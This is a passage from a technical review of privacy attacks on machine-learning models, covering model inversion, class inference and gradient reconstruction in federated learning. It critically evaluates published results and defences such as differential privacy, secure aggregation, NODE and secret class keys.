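Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, measured how common this kind of error is for attacks on finished models. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 model to check whether each synthetic face showed the same person as four real photos of the target. They first tested Gemini on real photos, and it labeled 94% of same-person pairs and 4% of different-person pairs as matches.

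The table gives some of the results. PPA and IFGMI are newer attacks that use a pretrained generator. The last two columns show how often the evaluation classifier accepted faces that Gemini had labeled right or wrong.

| Attack and target photos | Images used for the generator | Success by classifier | Success by Gemini | Classifier accepted, if Gemini said yes | Classifier accepted, if Gemini said no |
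|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | Photos from Flickr | 91.4% | 28.4% | 94.6% | 90.1% |
| IFGMI, FaceScrub | Faces in works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| PLGMI, CelebA | Other CelebA photos | 98.7% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| KED-MI, CelebA | Other CelebA photos | 73.1% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 69.8% |

No attack had a success rate above 80% when Gemini judged the results. The near agreement between the two success rates in the KED-MI row is misleading, because the classifier accepted almost the same share of wrong faces as right ones and so barely measured likeness. The success rates in *FedInverse* are therefore weaker evidence, since that paper used the same kind of score.

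Ho and colleagues explain the errors by comparing them to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to mislead a model. An attack searches for whatever raises the target model's score, and some of what it finds also raises the score of any model that learned the same task from the same data. As a control, they assigned ordinary photos of strangers to random FaceScrub identities. One evaluation classifier accepted 0.9% of these photos but 89% of PPA's failed faces.

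Gemini can make mistakes, and it may wrongly reject slightly distorted synthetic faces more often than real photos. But its error rate on real photos is far too low to explain a gap of 63 percentage points. Even so, Gemini recognised the right person in over 70% of the faces from the strongest attacks on CelebA. An attacker can therefore often learn what Alice looks like, though less often than the published success rates imply.

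### Participants who hold a whole class

Melis and colleagues object to the active attack with the invented label for a separate reason. They argue that it works by overfitting the shared model's representation of a class to one participant's data, which requires that participant to hold all the training data for the class. They knew of no deployment that met this condition.

In face and speaker recognition, a class can consist of one person's data, held by a single participant. *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels* (Yu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method for the case where each user has data from only one class. *FedFace* (2021) calls one identity per phone a "challenging but realistic scenario", and *IPFed* (2024) describes it as natural in user authentication because a device often belongs to one person. *Federated Learning of User Verification Models Without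 Sharing Embeddings* (2021) assigns each person's voice, face or handwriting samples to a separate participant, as does *FedHide* (2024) for voices and faces, with about 122 recordings or 365 photos per participant.

These experiments used public datasets, not deployed systems. *Improving on-device speaker verification using federated learning with privacy* (2020) comes closest to a deployment because it starts from a speaker verification system in production, but its federated model predicts vocal traits that many speakers share, not who is speaking. Melis and colleagues may therefore have been right about existing systems. The premise is still unsafe as a general assumption, because this kind of task naturally has one person per class. It can also fail in cross-silo learning, as hospital C's tuberculosis X-rays illustrate.

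However, the same designs can withhold what a participant needs for class inference. In Yu and colleagues' method, a shared network $g_\theta$ turns a photo $x$ into a list of numbers, and each user $c$ has a list of the same length, $w_c$, called a class embedding. The score for user $c$ is

$$s_c(x) = w_c^{\top} g_\theta(x)$$

Each user receives the shared network and their own class embedding, and trains both so that their photos score highly. Users can't push their photos away from other users' embeddings because they don't have access to those embeddings. On its own, this training could map every photo and every class embedding to the same point. The server prevents this by moving the class embeddings apart after each round.

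Suppose Alice and Bob both take part. Bob has $g_\theta$ but not Alice's $w_c$, so he cannot calculate the score he would need to maximise. The server has both $g_\theta$ and $w_c$ and could attack Alice directly. Yu and colleagues regard class embeddings as highly sensitive because they could help to identify users. *IPFed* describes a variant that withholds them from the server as well, in which each participant's device picks its class embedding at random and keeps it fixed.

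Melis and colleagues also question whether it is desirable, or even possible, for a classifier to prevent people from learning what a member of a class looks like. For a gender classifier, it is probably neither. For a face verification system, it is clearly desirable, and it is partly possible because Alice's phone only has to recognise Alice.

A server can also learn about one participant when several hold the same class. Wang and colleagues accept that Hitaj and colleagues' attack yields only generic class members. Wang and colleagues' own attack, mGAN-AI, generated rotated digits and faces with glasses. These are a breach even by Melis and colleagues' standard, because they reveal something about the victim's records that isn't true of the class in general. In one attack, Melis and colleagues similarly inferred whether the people in a participant's photos wore glasses, while the shared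 model was learning to classify gender or race.

### A test with unseen members

An experimenter can turn the second premise into a test. Suppose hospital C has 100 tuberculosis X-rays from 100 patients. The experimenter picks 50 at random for training, $\mathcal{D}_{in}$, and keeps the other 50 out, $\mathcal{D}_{out}$. After training the model and running the attack, the experimenter calculates what share of the $N$ outputs are closer to a training X-ray than to any unseen one:

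$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[d(\hat{x}_j, \mathcal{D}_{in}) < d(\hat{x}_j, \mathcal{D}_{out})\big]$$

Here $d(\hat{x}_j, \mathcal{D})$ is the distance from output $j$ to the nearest record in $\mathcal{D}$. If the attack reveals only what tuberculosis looks like, $T$ should average about 50% over many random splits. A value consistently above 50% means the outputs contain information about the specific training X-rays.

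A single split could give a misleading result, because one half may happen to contain more typical X-rays. Suppose $T$ is 70%. The experimenter can swap the halves, train a new model on the 50 held-out X-rays and repeat the attack. If 70% of the new outputs are still closer to the original training half, that half is more typical. If 70% are now closer to the other half, the outputs depend on the training data.

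Several details affect the answer:

- The attacker's public images must not include X-rays from either half. Otherwise the generator could have learned them directly.
- The distance should be sensitive to what distinguishes one patient from another. If it uses features from a neural network, that network must not have trained on either half.
- If a patient has several X-rays, they should all go in the same half. Otherwise an unseen X-ray may show the same ribs as a training one, which would hide a leak about the patient.
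- An average can miss a single leaked record. The experimenter should also check whether the closest matches of all involve training X-rays much more often than unseen ones.

Training on half of Alice's photos and holding out the rest would show whether particular photos leak. A test of whether her appearance leaks should instead check whether people recognise her in the output, as Ho and colleagues did with Gemini. This test does not need a split, because the model has no class for people outside the training data, so the attacker would have nothing to target.

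Hitaj and colleagues compared their synthetic digits only with training images, so they didn't test whether the digits were closer to those images than to unseen ones. The 2015 face experiment used unseen photos, but only to test whether people recognised the target. An attacker can't test for closeness to the training data because it doesn't have the victim's records. Some gradient attacks, however, can certify a recovered record without access to the originals.

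### Ten attacks on the same data

Wen and colleagues compared ten attacks under the same conditions. Seven search for inputs or use a generator to produce members of a chosen class: the 2015 face attack, DeepDream, DeepInversion, GMI (which the benchmark calls Revealer), KED-MI, PLGMI and Inv-Alignment. Inv-Alignment treats the target model as the first half of an autoencoder and trains a second half to turn its outputs back into images. The other three are Haim and colleagues' attack on a binary classifier, Zhu and colleagues' gradient matching, and Updates-Leak, which compares a model's outputs before and after an update.

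The main experiments used CelebA photos of 1,000 people. Wen and colleagues trained models on balanced sets of 1,000 to 20,000 photos, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. They gave a separate set of 30,000 photos to the attacks that needed one. For the seven class-based attacks, they generated as many images as there were photos in the model's training set.

As the training set grew, Revealer's outputs became more like the training photos as a collection, with FID improving from 116.7 to 93.0. But coverage, the share of training photos that are the nearest match by PSNR to at least one output, fell from 100% to 32%. Wen and colleagues take this decline as evidence that current attacks capture general information about the training data rather than individual records.

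The 100% figure does not measure how well the attack works, however, because Wen and colleagues looked for each output's nearest photo only among photos of the same person. A balanced set of 1,000 photos of 1,000 people has one photo of each person, so every output automatically matches that photo. The 2015 face attack could reach 100% for the same reason.

The lowest possible coverage also falls as the number of photos per person, $n$, rises, because an attack that always matched the same photo of each person would cover only $1/n$ of the photos. The table compares Revealer's coverage with this minimum and with the coverage expected if each output matched a random photo of the right person, which is $1-(1-1/n)^n$ with $n$ outputs per person.

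| Training photos | Photos per person | Revealer's FID | Revealer's coverage | Minimum coverage | Random matching | Model's memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 116.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 103.4 | 61% | 50% | 75% | 0.98 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 94.9 | 44% | 20% | 67% | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 94.0 | 37% | 10% | 65% | 0.54 |
| 15,000 | 15 | 93.8 | 34% | 7% | 64% | 0.39 |
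| 20,000 | 20 | 93.0 | 32% | 5% | 64% | 0.30 |

Much of the initial drop in coverage is therefore arithmetic. But Revealer's coverage continues to fall from 5,000 photos onwards, where random matching would keep it nearly constant. Its outputs for each person increasingly cluster around a few photos, which fits Wen and colleagues' interpretation. The outputs of KED-MI and PLGMI cluster even more, with coverage of 15% and 14% at 20,000 photos.

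Although the percentage of photos matched is lower at 20,000 photos, the number is higher. Revealer's outputs match about 6,400 different photos, compared with 1,000 in the smallest set. But a match doesn't mean that the attack recovered the photo. Revealer's average PSNR was only 9.1 dB in the smallest set and 10.7 dB in the largest, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Even this small improvement may come from choosing the nearest of 20 photos of each person, instead of having only one to compare.

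Li and colleagues combine coverage and distance in a single score. They match each output to the nearest training record, as Wen and colleagues do, and collect the distances for training record $i$ in a set $S_i$. One version of the score is

$$\mathrm{DDCS}_{best} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{tar}|}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{\min(S_i) + c},$$

where records without a match contribute zero and the constant $c$ keeps the score finite. Duplicate outputs don't change it, whereas they can worsen FID. With this approach, Li and colleagues found that many training photos had no match at all, even under PPA, which they considered the most advanced attack.

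But the score can rank a serious leak below a mild one. Suppose hospital C has four X-rays and $c$ is 1. An attack that perfectly copies one X-ray and misses the others scores 0.25. An attack that comes within a distance of 1 of all four scores 0.5, though it may have copied none of them. Like coverage, the score needs a comparison with unseen records.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the attacks reveal anything beyond the attacker's own data. When they replaced the CelebA photos used to train the generators with photos from another collection, the GAN-based attacks became only moderately worse. They also trained a model on ordinary photos mixed with photos that had a black square in one corner. Revealer and DeepInversion reproduced the square, while Inv-Alignment didn't, even when its own training data included photos with the square. So the better attacks extract information from the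 model. But the square appeared in many training photos, so it is a shared feature, like the glasses in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and doesn't identify an individual record.

### Whether memorisation makes records recoverable

If a model depends heavily on particular records, its representation of a class might include details from them. Wen and colleagues measured this dependence by averaging Feldman's memorisation score over the first 1,000 training photos. The average fell from 1.00 for the smallest training set to 0.30 for the largest (last column of the table). FID was a misleading guide to memorisation for Revealer, since it improved as memorisation fell.

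They therefore asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can compare images, to judge likeness directly. They chose 1,000 photos that were in all six training sets. For each photo, they took the closest output by PSNR from each of the six attacks and asked GPT-4o five times which of the six looked most like the original. The table shows how many of the 1,000 majority votes went to each training set size. VGG16 is a convolutional network, while Swin and MAE are transformers, a newer type of network.

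| Attack and model | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealer, VGG16 | 349 | 182 | 188 | 133 | 94 | 54 |
| PLGMI, VGG16 | 325 | 133 | 162 | 192 | 120 | 68 |
| PLGMI, Swin | 101 | 435 | 229 | 185 | 46 | 4 |
| PLGMI, MAE | 79 | 233 | 312 | 275 | 76 | 25 |

On VGG16, the smallest training set gave the best results most often, and the largest gave the worst in every row. Two other AI models gave broadly similar results for a version of PLGMI on a pretrained VGG16. Wen and colleagues conclude that memorisation and reconstruction are strongly correlated. The transformer results support this conclusion less well, because the smallest set gave poor results. Wen and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data before they learn the details of individual photos.

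The experiment can't separate memorisation from class size. In the smallest set, Alice has only one photo, so a typical likeness of her reproduces that photo. In the largest set she has 20, and an equally good likeness will usually be closer to one of the other 19 than to that one. The votes would therefore favour small sets even if the model stored only each person's typical appearance in its training photos.

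Two other experiments kept the training set the same and changed what the model could learn. In the first, Wen and colleagues trained a model on other data before fine-tuning it on the target photos. GPT-4o preferred this model's outputs for at least 983 of the 1,000 photos at every training-set size. In the second, they narrowed the model's last layer from 2,048 numbers to 512 or 128, and the original version won 917 of 1,000 votes for the smallest set and 742 for the largest. A model that learns more features gives better images, but those features could equally improve the likeness to photos of Alice outside the training set, which GPT-4o was not shown.

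The evidence from text avoids the problem of class size because each score measures the likeness to one particular training text. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on sets of 1,000 to 20,000 texts, then gave it the first three words of a training text and compared its continuation with the original. They used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share and is 1 for identical texts. Between the smallest set and the largest, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.10 for sentences from film reviews and from 0.41 to 0.26 for news articles. This is better evidence that models trained on less data expose individual records, but it concerns data reconstruction from a model that generates text, and the attacker must already know how the text begins.

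Research on class inference still lacks a comparison between training records and unseen members of the same class, at several levels of memorisation but with the same number of records per class. If $T$ rose with memorisation, the synthetic images would be leaking training records. If $T$ stayed near 50%, memorisation would not be making these attacks any better at revealing individual records.

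## How protections fare against each attack

Most protections hide or blur what a particular record or participant contributed to the shared model. This can stop data reconstruction but does little against class inference. A class inference attacker needs only a model that has learned the class, which is also what the participants are training it to do.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the participants' updates, so a passive server has to reconstruct records from a larger mixture. With thousands of phones, the mixture covers far more records than any passive attack has separated. The protection is much weaker with only a few participants. If three hospitals each compute one gradient from 20 X-rays, the sum is equivalent to a single gradient from 60 records. *SPEAR++* recovered complete batches of 65 small photos from a network that starts with a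 wide fully connected layer. The server might recover the X-rays on such a network, though the sum wouldn't show which hospital each one came from.

An active server can weaken the protection further by making every gradient except the victim's vanish, or by altering the model to make individual records separable within the sum.

Secure aggregation doesn't stop class inference, because it doesn't change the shared model. Hitaj and colleagues point out that Google's protocol is meant to protect only against the server, while their attacker is a participant who downloads the model like everyone else. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue and colleagues make the same point about homomorphic encryption, which lets a server combine updates without decrypting them. But secure aggregation does prevent a passive server from using mGAN-AI for class inference against a single participant, because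 that attack needs the victim's separate update. Secure aggregation requires extra computation and communication, but it barely affects accuracy because the masks it adds to the updates cancel out.

### Limits on recovering one record

Record-level differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result. The standard method, DP-SGD, scales down each record's gradient so that its length is at most $C$, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum. This protects records from parties who see only the noisy result, but not from a server that adds the noise itself.

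Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, turned this guarantee into a limit on data reconstruction. Their attacker knows every training record except one, and wants to produce something within a chosen distance of it. Let $\kappa$ be the attacker's chance of success with the best possible guess before seeing the model. If training is $\varepsilon$-differentially private, with $\delta = 0$, the chance of success afterwards is at most

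$$\gamma = \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the missing record is a photo of a car, and the attacker wants the four digits on its licence plate. A blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries. The attacker succeeds at most 0.03% of the time with $\varepsilon = 1$, 1.5% with $\varepsilon = 5$, and 30% with $\varepsilon = 8$. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

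An attacker who knows little about an X-ray beforehand is far less likely to guess the whole image, so the same formula allows a much larger $\varepsilon$. Balle and colleagues prove that if the attacker knows only that a record of $d$ numbers lies somewhere in a ball, the chance of a close reconstruction shrinks exponentially with $d$, as long as $\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than $d$. They also trained handwriting classifiers with differential privacy and found that even a large $\varepsilon$ stopped their attack, with a negligible loss in the classifiers' accuracy. Under strong privacy, the attack still produced realistic but incorrect digits.

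That attack used only the finished model, whereas a server in federated learning receives gradients throughout training. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gave the attacker all the noisy gradients. Its version of gradient matching began to work well at an $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

They also derived a tighter limit directly from the noise. If every training step uses the whole dataset, their limit after $T$ steps works out as

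$$\gamma = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \sqrt{T}/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the attacker has narrowed the missing record down to ten equally likely candidates, and training takes 100 steps with $\sigma = 10$. The attacker can then pick the right candidate at most 39% of the time. For the same training, an earlier limit by Balle and colleagues gives 52%. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the corresponding $\varepsilon$ is about 4.4.

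Hayes and colleagues tested how close an attack could get to their limit. Their attack calculated the gradient each candidate record would have produced at each step, then picked the candidate whose gradients best matched the noisy ones over the whole of training. On CIFAR-10, it came very close to the limit. An attacker can adapt to noise in this way because the true record's contribution adds up over many steps, while the noise partly cancels out.

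Accuracy falls as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. Hayes and colleagues trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.9% without differential privacy, 91.3% with $\varepsilon = 100$, 89.1% with $\varepsilon = 10$ and 61.9% with $\varepsilon = 1$. Developers who only need to prevent the reconstruction of whole records can therefore choose a fairly large $\varepsilon$ and keep most of the accuracy.

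But $\varepsilon$ alone doesn't determine the risk. In another experiment, with ten candidates, Hayes and colleagues varied the share of the dataset used in each step and adjusted the noise to keep $\varepsilon$ at 4. The attack succeeded about 15% of the time when each step used about 1% of the records, and about 32% of the time when each step used nearly all of them.

### What the limits leave out

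These limits depend on the record that is easiest to guess. Suppose 30% of a hospital's reports say only "no abnormality". An attacker who always guesses that text is right 30% of the time, so with $\varepsilon = 2$ the simple formula sets no limit, even for a long report about a rare disease. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) avoids this by starting from the chance that the specific reconstruction attempted would have succeeded anyway.

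An attacker may also want less than a whole record. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) covers several such goals, including finding a description that fits exactly one person in the data. For comparison, it uses a limit by Cohen and Nissim, under which the chance of success is at most $n(e^{\varepsilon}w + \delta)$, where $n$ is the number of records and $w$ is the largest share of the population that the description may fit. For 1,000 patients, a description that fits one person in a million, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, the limit is about 0.3%.

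*Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) reduces the noise by guaranteeing only that a record is hard to distinguish from records within a distance $r$ of it, instead of from every possible record. A smaller $r$ requires less noise for the same numerical limit on reconstruction. However, the limit then applies only to an attacker choosing among records within that distance, so an attacker may still be able to tell two very different patients apart.

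Differential privacy also makes it harder to trust a reconstruction. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that even if an attack produces a plausible record, differential privacy limits the probability that the record was in the training data. The added noise would also disturb the exact relationships between gradients that some methods use to certify recovered records.

Record-level differential privacy does not hide what a class looks like. If all 100 of hospital C's tuberculosis X-rays show a shadow in the upper lung, a model trained without any one of them can still learn about the shadow from the other 99. The model can therefore still contain all the information needed for class inference.

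### Ten photos of one person

The record-level guarantee also weakens when several records concern the same person. Suppose Alice's phone holds ten photos of her, and training is differentially private with $\varepsilon = 1$ for each photo. Removing one photo changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e$. To remove all ten, one can apply this limit ten times, so the factor is at most

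$$e^{10 \times 1} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

A differential privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one record becomes $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ records, a rule known as group privacy. For example, if $\varepsilon = 1$ and the training data includes ten of Alice's photos, an outcome with a probability of one in a million without those photos could have a probability of about 2% with them. If the data included only one of her photos, the limit would be less than three in a million.

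The $\delta$ term grows too. If $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$ for one photo, it's about 0.13 for ten. The factor of 22,000 is an upper limit, so Alice's photos may reveal far less, but the guarantee no longer rules out a serious leak about what she looks like.

### Hiding a whole participant

Participant-level differential privacy limits the combined effect of all of one participant's data. For Alice's phone, $\varepsilon = 1$ covers all ten photos together. This makes it the natural protection when a class consists of one person's data, but it requires much more noise than protecting each photo separately.

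The amount of noise depends on how much one participant can change the average. If $n$ participants have equal weights and each update has a length of at most $S$, adding or removing one participant's update changes the average by about $S/n$. The server adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma S/n$ to each of the model's $d$ parameters. The total length of the noise is then about

$$\frac{\sigma S \sqrt{d}}{n}$$

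For a million parameters and $\sigma = 1$, the length of the noise is $0.1S$ with 10,000 phones but about $333S$ with three hospitals. The average update can't be longer than $S$, so with three hospitals the noise would overwhelm it.

Even a better algorithm also couldn't hide Hospital C's participation without hiding almost everything the model could learn about tuberculosis, because C has all the tuberculosis X-rays. If a model trained without C has a 1% chance of labelling a particular tuberculosis X-ray correctly, a model trained with C at $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$ has at most a 2.7% chance. Class inference would probably fail, but the classifier would be useless for detecting tuberculosis.

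If hundreds of hospitals had tuberculosis patients, the model could learn the disease without depending much on any one hospital. An attacker could still produce a typical tuberculosis X-ray, but it would reveal little about hospital C. Participant-level differential privacy can therefore prevent an attacker from learning what is unique to one participant, but it can't hide a class that many participants share.

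A model can learn a class that several participants share without revealing any individual participant's records. Hitaj and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about shared classes when they write that "either the learning machine learns successfully, or data is kept private", though they are right about a class that only one participant holds.

### Hitaj and colleagues' privacy experiments

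Hitaj and colleagues tested their GAN attack against the noise scheme that Shokri and Shmatikov designed for collaborative training. In each pass over its data, a participant divides a total privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, equally among the parameters it uploads. It uses eight ninths of each share to choose whether to upload the parameter, and the rest to add noise to the value.

When the two-participant tests on digits and faces were repeated with privacy budgets of 100 and 10 per parameter, training took longer than without noise, but the attacker still recovered recognisable images. With a budget of 0.01 per parameter, the model's accuracy didn't improve, so the attacker's generator had nothing to learn from and the attack failed.

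These budgets are far too large to test differential privacy properly. The MNIST network has about 106,000 parameters. If a participant uploads a tenth of them with a budget of 10 each, the total $\varepsilon$ is over 100,000 for a single pass. Even the test with a budget of 0.01 per parameter, in which participants uploaded every parameter, had a total of about 1,000. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that an $\varepsilon$ this large may offer little protection, and note that newer methods could reduce it to a single digit. They predict that their attack would still work whenever the model learns, but they didn't test this.

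The preprint's abstract called differential privacy "utterly futile" against the attack. The published abstract states more carefully that record-level differential privacy "is not designed to address our attack". The published wording is better because record-level privacy doesn't guarantee that what a class looks like stays hidden, and the experiments didn't include participant-level privacy.

### Pruning, compression and small amounts of noise

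Other protections change the gradient without offering a formal guarantee. Gradient pruning, for example, sets the smallest entries to zero. In the earlier example, the record (2, −1, 3) produced a weight gradient of (1, −0.5, 1.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5. If the participant prunes the two smallest entries, only 1 and 1.5 remain. The attacker can no longer calculate the record by division, but still knows that the third value is one and a half times the first.

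Pruning also leaves plenty of information in a large network. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so removing 90% of the entries leaves over a million, while a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 photos contains only 49,152 numbers. An attacker can adapt by matching only the surviving entries.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, November 2026) compares several protections on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and chest X-rays. The table gives some of the X-ray results. The last three columns show the SSIM between the originals and the reconstructions, so lower scores mean better protection. Among the attacks, CI-Net searches with a large generative network, and DGGI uses a diffusion model. Among the protections, Soteria masks part of the gradient of the last fully connected layer, and gradient dropout alters randomly chosen entries.

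| Protection | Accuracy | Geiping and colleagues' attack | CI-Net | DGGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.333 | 0.951 | 0.757 |
| Pruning | 86.1% | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.119 |
| Dual gradient pruning, a variant | 89.2% | 0.019 | 0.848 | 0.111 |
| Noise, scale 0.001 | 85.2% | 0.296 | 0.802 | 0.620 |
| Noise, scale 0.004 | 85.0% | 0.033 | 0.178 | 0.276 |
| Soteria | 89.0% | 0.037 | 0.962 | 0.183 |
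| Gradient dropout | 86.2% | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.143 |
| NODE, cosine 0.2 | 89.8% | 0.013 | 0.286 | 0.114 |
| NODE, cosine 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.012 | 0.058 | 0.109 |

A protection that stops an older attack may do little against a newer one. Soteria reduced the score of Geiping and colleagues' attack from 0.333 to 0.037 but gave no protection against CI-Net. An attacker who knows that Soteria changes only one layer can also leave that layer out of the search. Pruning worked better on X-rays than on CIFAR-10, where CI-Net's score fell only from 0.987 to 0.851 when participants pruned 90% of the entries.

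Ren and Zhang label the noise rows DP-SGD, but by their definition, the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.4% of the clipping limit. In the calculation with ten candidates above, it was ten times the limit. These rows therefore measure how much a little noise disrupts particular attacks, not what would be lost by adding enough noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

The setting also favoured the attacker. Three participants each took one local step with a batch of 16, on a ResNet-18 with Sigmoid activations, which Ren and Zhang say make the network easier to attack. The protections might rank differently on ordinary networks or with more local steps.

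None of these methods is likely to stop class inference if the model remains accurate. Hitaj and colleagues' generator still produced recognisable digits when participants uploaded only 10% of their parameter changes, a form of compression. Yue and colleagues suggest studying a stronger form, in which participants send randomised signs instead of full numbers. Updates would then reveal less about particular records, but the shared model would still have to learn the classes.

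### Noise at right angles to the gradient

The last two rows of the table are for NODE, Ren and Zhang's own method. They describe every gradient-based protection as a function that replaces the true gradient $g$ with a protected one, $g'$. They want training with $g'$ to reach about the same loss as training with $g$, and they want any image that would produce $g'$ to be far from the real one.

According to the analysis, DP-SGD fails the training condition because its noise stays the same size while the gradients shrink, so the noise dominates late in training. Pruning meets the training condition but doesn't guarantee enough distance between the reconstructed and original images.

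NODE adds noise only at right angles to the gradient $g$, scaled to keep the cosine of the angle between $g$ and the noisy gradient $g'$ constant. If the gradient is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and the chosen cosine is 0.2, NODE might add (−19.6, 14.7). The participant would then send (−16.6, 18.7), which has a length of 25. The step in the original direction is unchanged. The noise points in a random direction each time, so it tends to cancel out over many steps, and it shrinks as the gradient shrinks.

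The table suggests that NODE offers a good trade-off. With a cosine of 0.1, it reduced CI-Net's score from 0.951 to 0.058 and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Ren and Zhang also state that, under a condition on the size of individual gradients, NODE has the same differential privacy guarantee as DP-SGD with a suitable amount of noise.

This can't be right under the usual definition of differential privacy. With a cosine of 0.2, the protected gradient is always exactly five times as long as the true one. If one extra X-ray changes the true length from 5 to 5.1, the protected length changes from 25 to 25.5. An attacker who knows all the other X-rays can tell with certainty whether the extra one was present, which no finite $\varepsilon$ with $\delta$ below 1 allows.

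An attack adapted to NODE could also exploit the fixed angle. Suppose a participant trained on a single X-ray, and the server has ten candidates for it. The right candidate's gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the protected gradient. If a wrong candidate's gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with the true gradient, its cosine with the protected gradient would be about 0.18. In 11 million dimensions, the random noise typically changes that figure by only about 0.0001, so the server could identify the right X-ray almost every time. Hayes and colleagues' attack on DP-SGD uses the same idea.

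Reconstruction without a list of candidates is harder, and NODE did well against the five existing attacks that Ren and Zhang tested. Those results are evidence that NODE disrupts current searches, but they don't establish that it removes the information from the gradient.

### Defences that may help a malicious participant

Some protections may make reconstruction easier for another participant. The attacker that Yue and colleagues describe benefits when training goes badly, so a protection that slows training could help that attacker.

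In tests of local noise, which each participant adds before sending its update, stronger noise tended to lower the reconstruction error during the first 20 rounds. Later, it could raise the error, as expected. The strongest noise, with a reported $\varepsilon$ of 1.2, reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 73% to 59% even without an active attack.

The same study found a similar effect with robust aggregation, which servers use to limit the influence of malicious updates. One method, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. This removes outliers, but also the protection of averaging. If the server applies only hospital B's update, hospital A can calculate that update exactly by comparing two consecutive shared models. Krum reduced accuracy on MNIST from 82% to 59% when the attacker was passive, and made reconstruction easier. In other cases a defence helped. For example, taking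 the median of the updates raised the reconstruction error when the attacker sent negative gradients on Fashion-MNIST.

Yue and colleagues report that a badly chosen defence can improve reconstructions by 10–15%. An improvement is plausible, but it is unclear how much it matters, because even their best reconstructions had about the same error as a plain grey image. Noise could also lower the average error by making the outputs blander, without revealing more about any record.

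### Keeping the class scores secret

A protection aimed specifically at class inference has to deny the attacker the score it wants to maximise. Sariyildiz, Cinbis and Ayday (2020), in *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning*, do this with secret class keys. It resembles the methods for one-person classes that keep class embeddings private:

1. Before training, each participant generates a random list of numbers, called a key, for each of its classes, and scales it to length 1.
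2. The shared network turns an image $x$ into a list of the same length, $\phi(x)$, also scaled to length 1.
3. The score for class $c$ is the dot product of $\phi(x)$ and the key $\psi_c$. Each participant trains the network to raise this score for its own images.
4. Participants share changes to the network but keep their keys secret.

Hospital A can download the network, but without hospital C's key it can't calculate a tuberculosis score. It could guess a key at random, but two random keys with thousands of entries are almost always nearly at right angles, about 1.41 apart. In tests where Sariyildiz and colleagues controlled the distance, the attacker's reconstructed digits became unrecognisable once its key was 0.5 or more from the real one, and faces became unrecognisable at about 1.1.

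Long keys would normally require many more trainable parameters. Sariyildiz and colleagues avoid this by adding a final layer with fixed random weights. When five participants all attacked with random keys of 16,384 entries, a separate classifier recognised none of the synthetic digits as the intended ones. When the attacker had the exact key, the GAN attack worked as before. Shorter keys were less safe. With 128 entries, an attacker who guessed a key at random still produced a face that probably belonged to one of the classes.

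The key-based method had little effect on accuracy. In centralised training, it scored 94.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.0% for cross-entropy, and 73.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.2% for cross-entropy. In collaborative training, the fixed layer mostly slowed learning.

The keys do not protect against data reconstruction, because the participant still sends an update computed from its records. If the network has a fully connected layer, division can recover that layer's input with any loss function.

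The protection against class inference also has two gaps. First, if the participants want a classifier that covers every class, they have to publish their keys after training, and anyone with the finished model can then run class inference on it. Second, training pulls the network's output for each tuberculosis X-ray towards C's secret key. If hospital A finds one tuberculosis X-ray in a textbook and runs it through the network, the output may closely approximate the key. A cosine similarity of 0.875 would put it within 0.5 of the real key, close to where the attack on digits began to work. None of Sariyildiz and colleagues' three attack experiments gave the attacker such an image, so their results support the method only against an attacker who has no example of the class.
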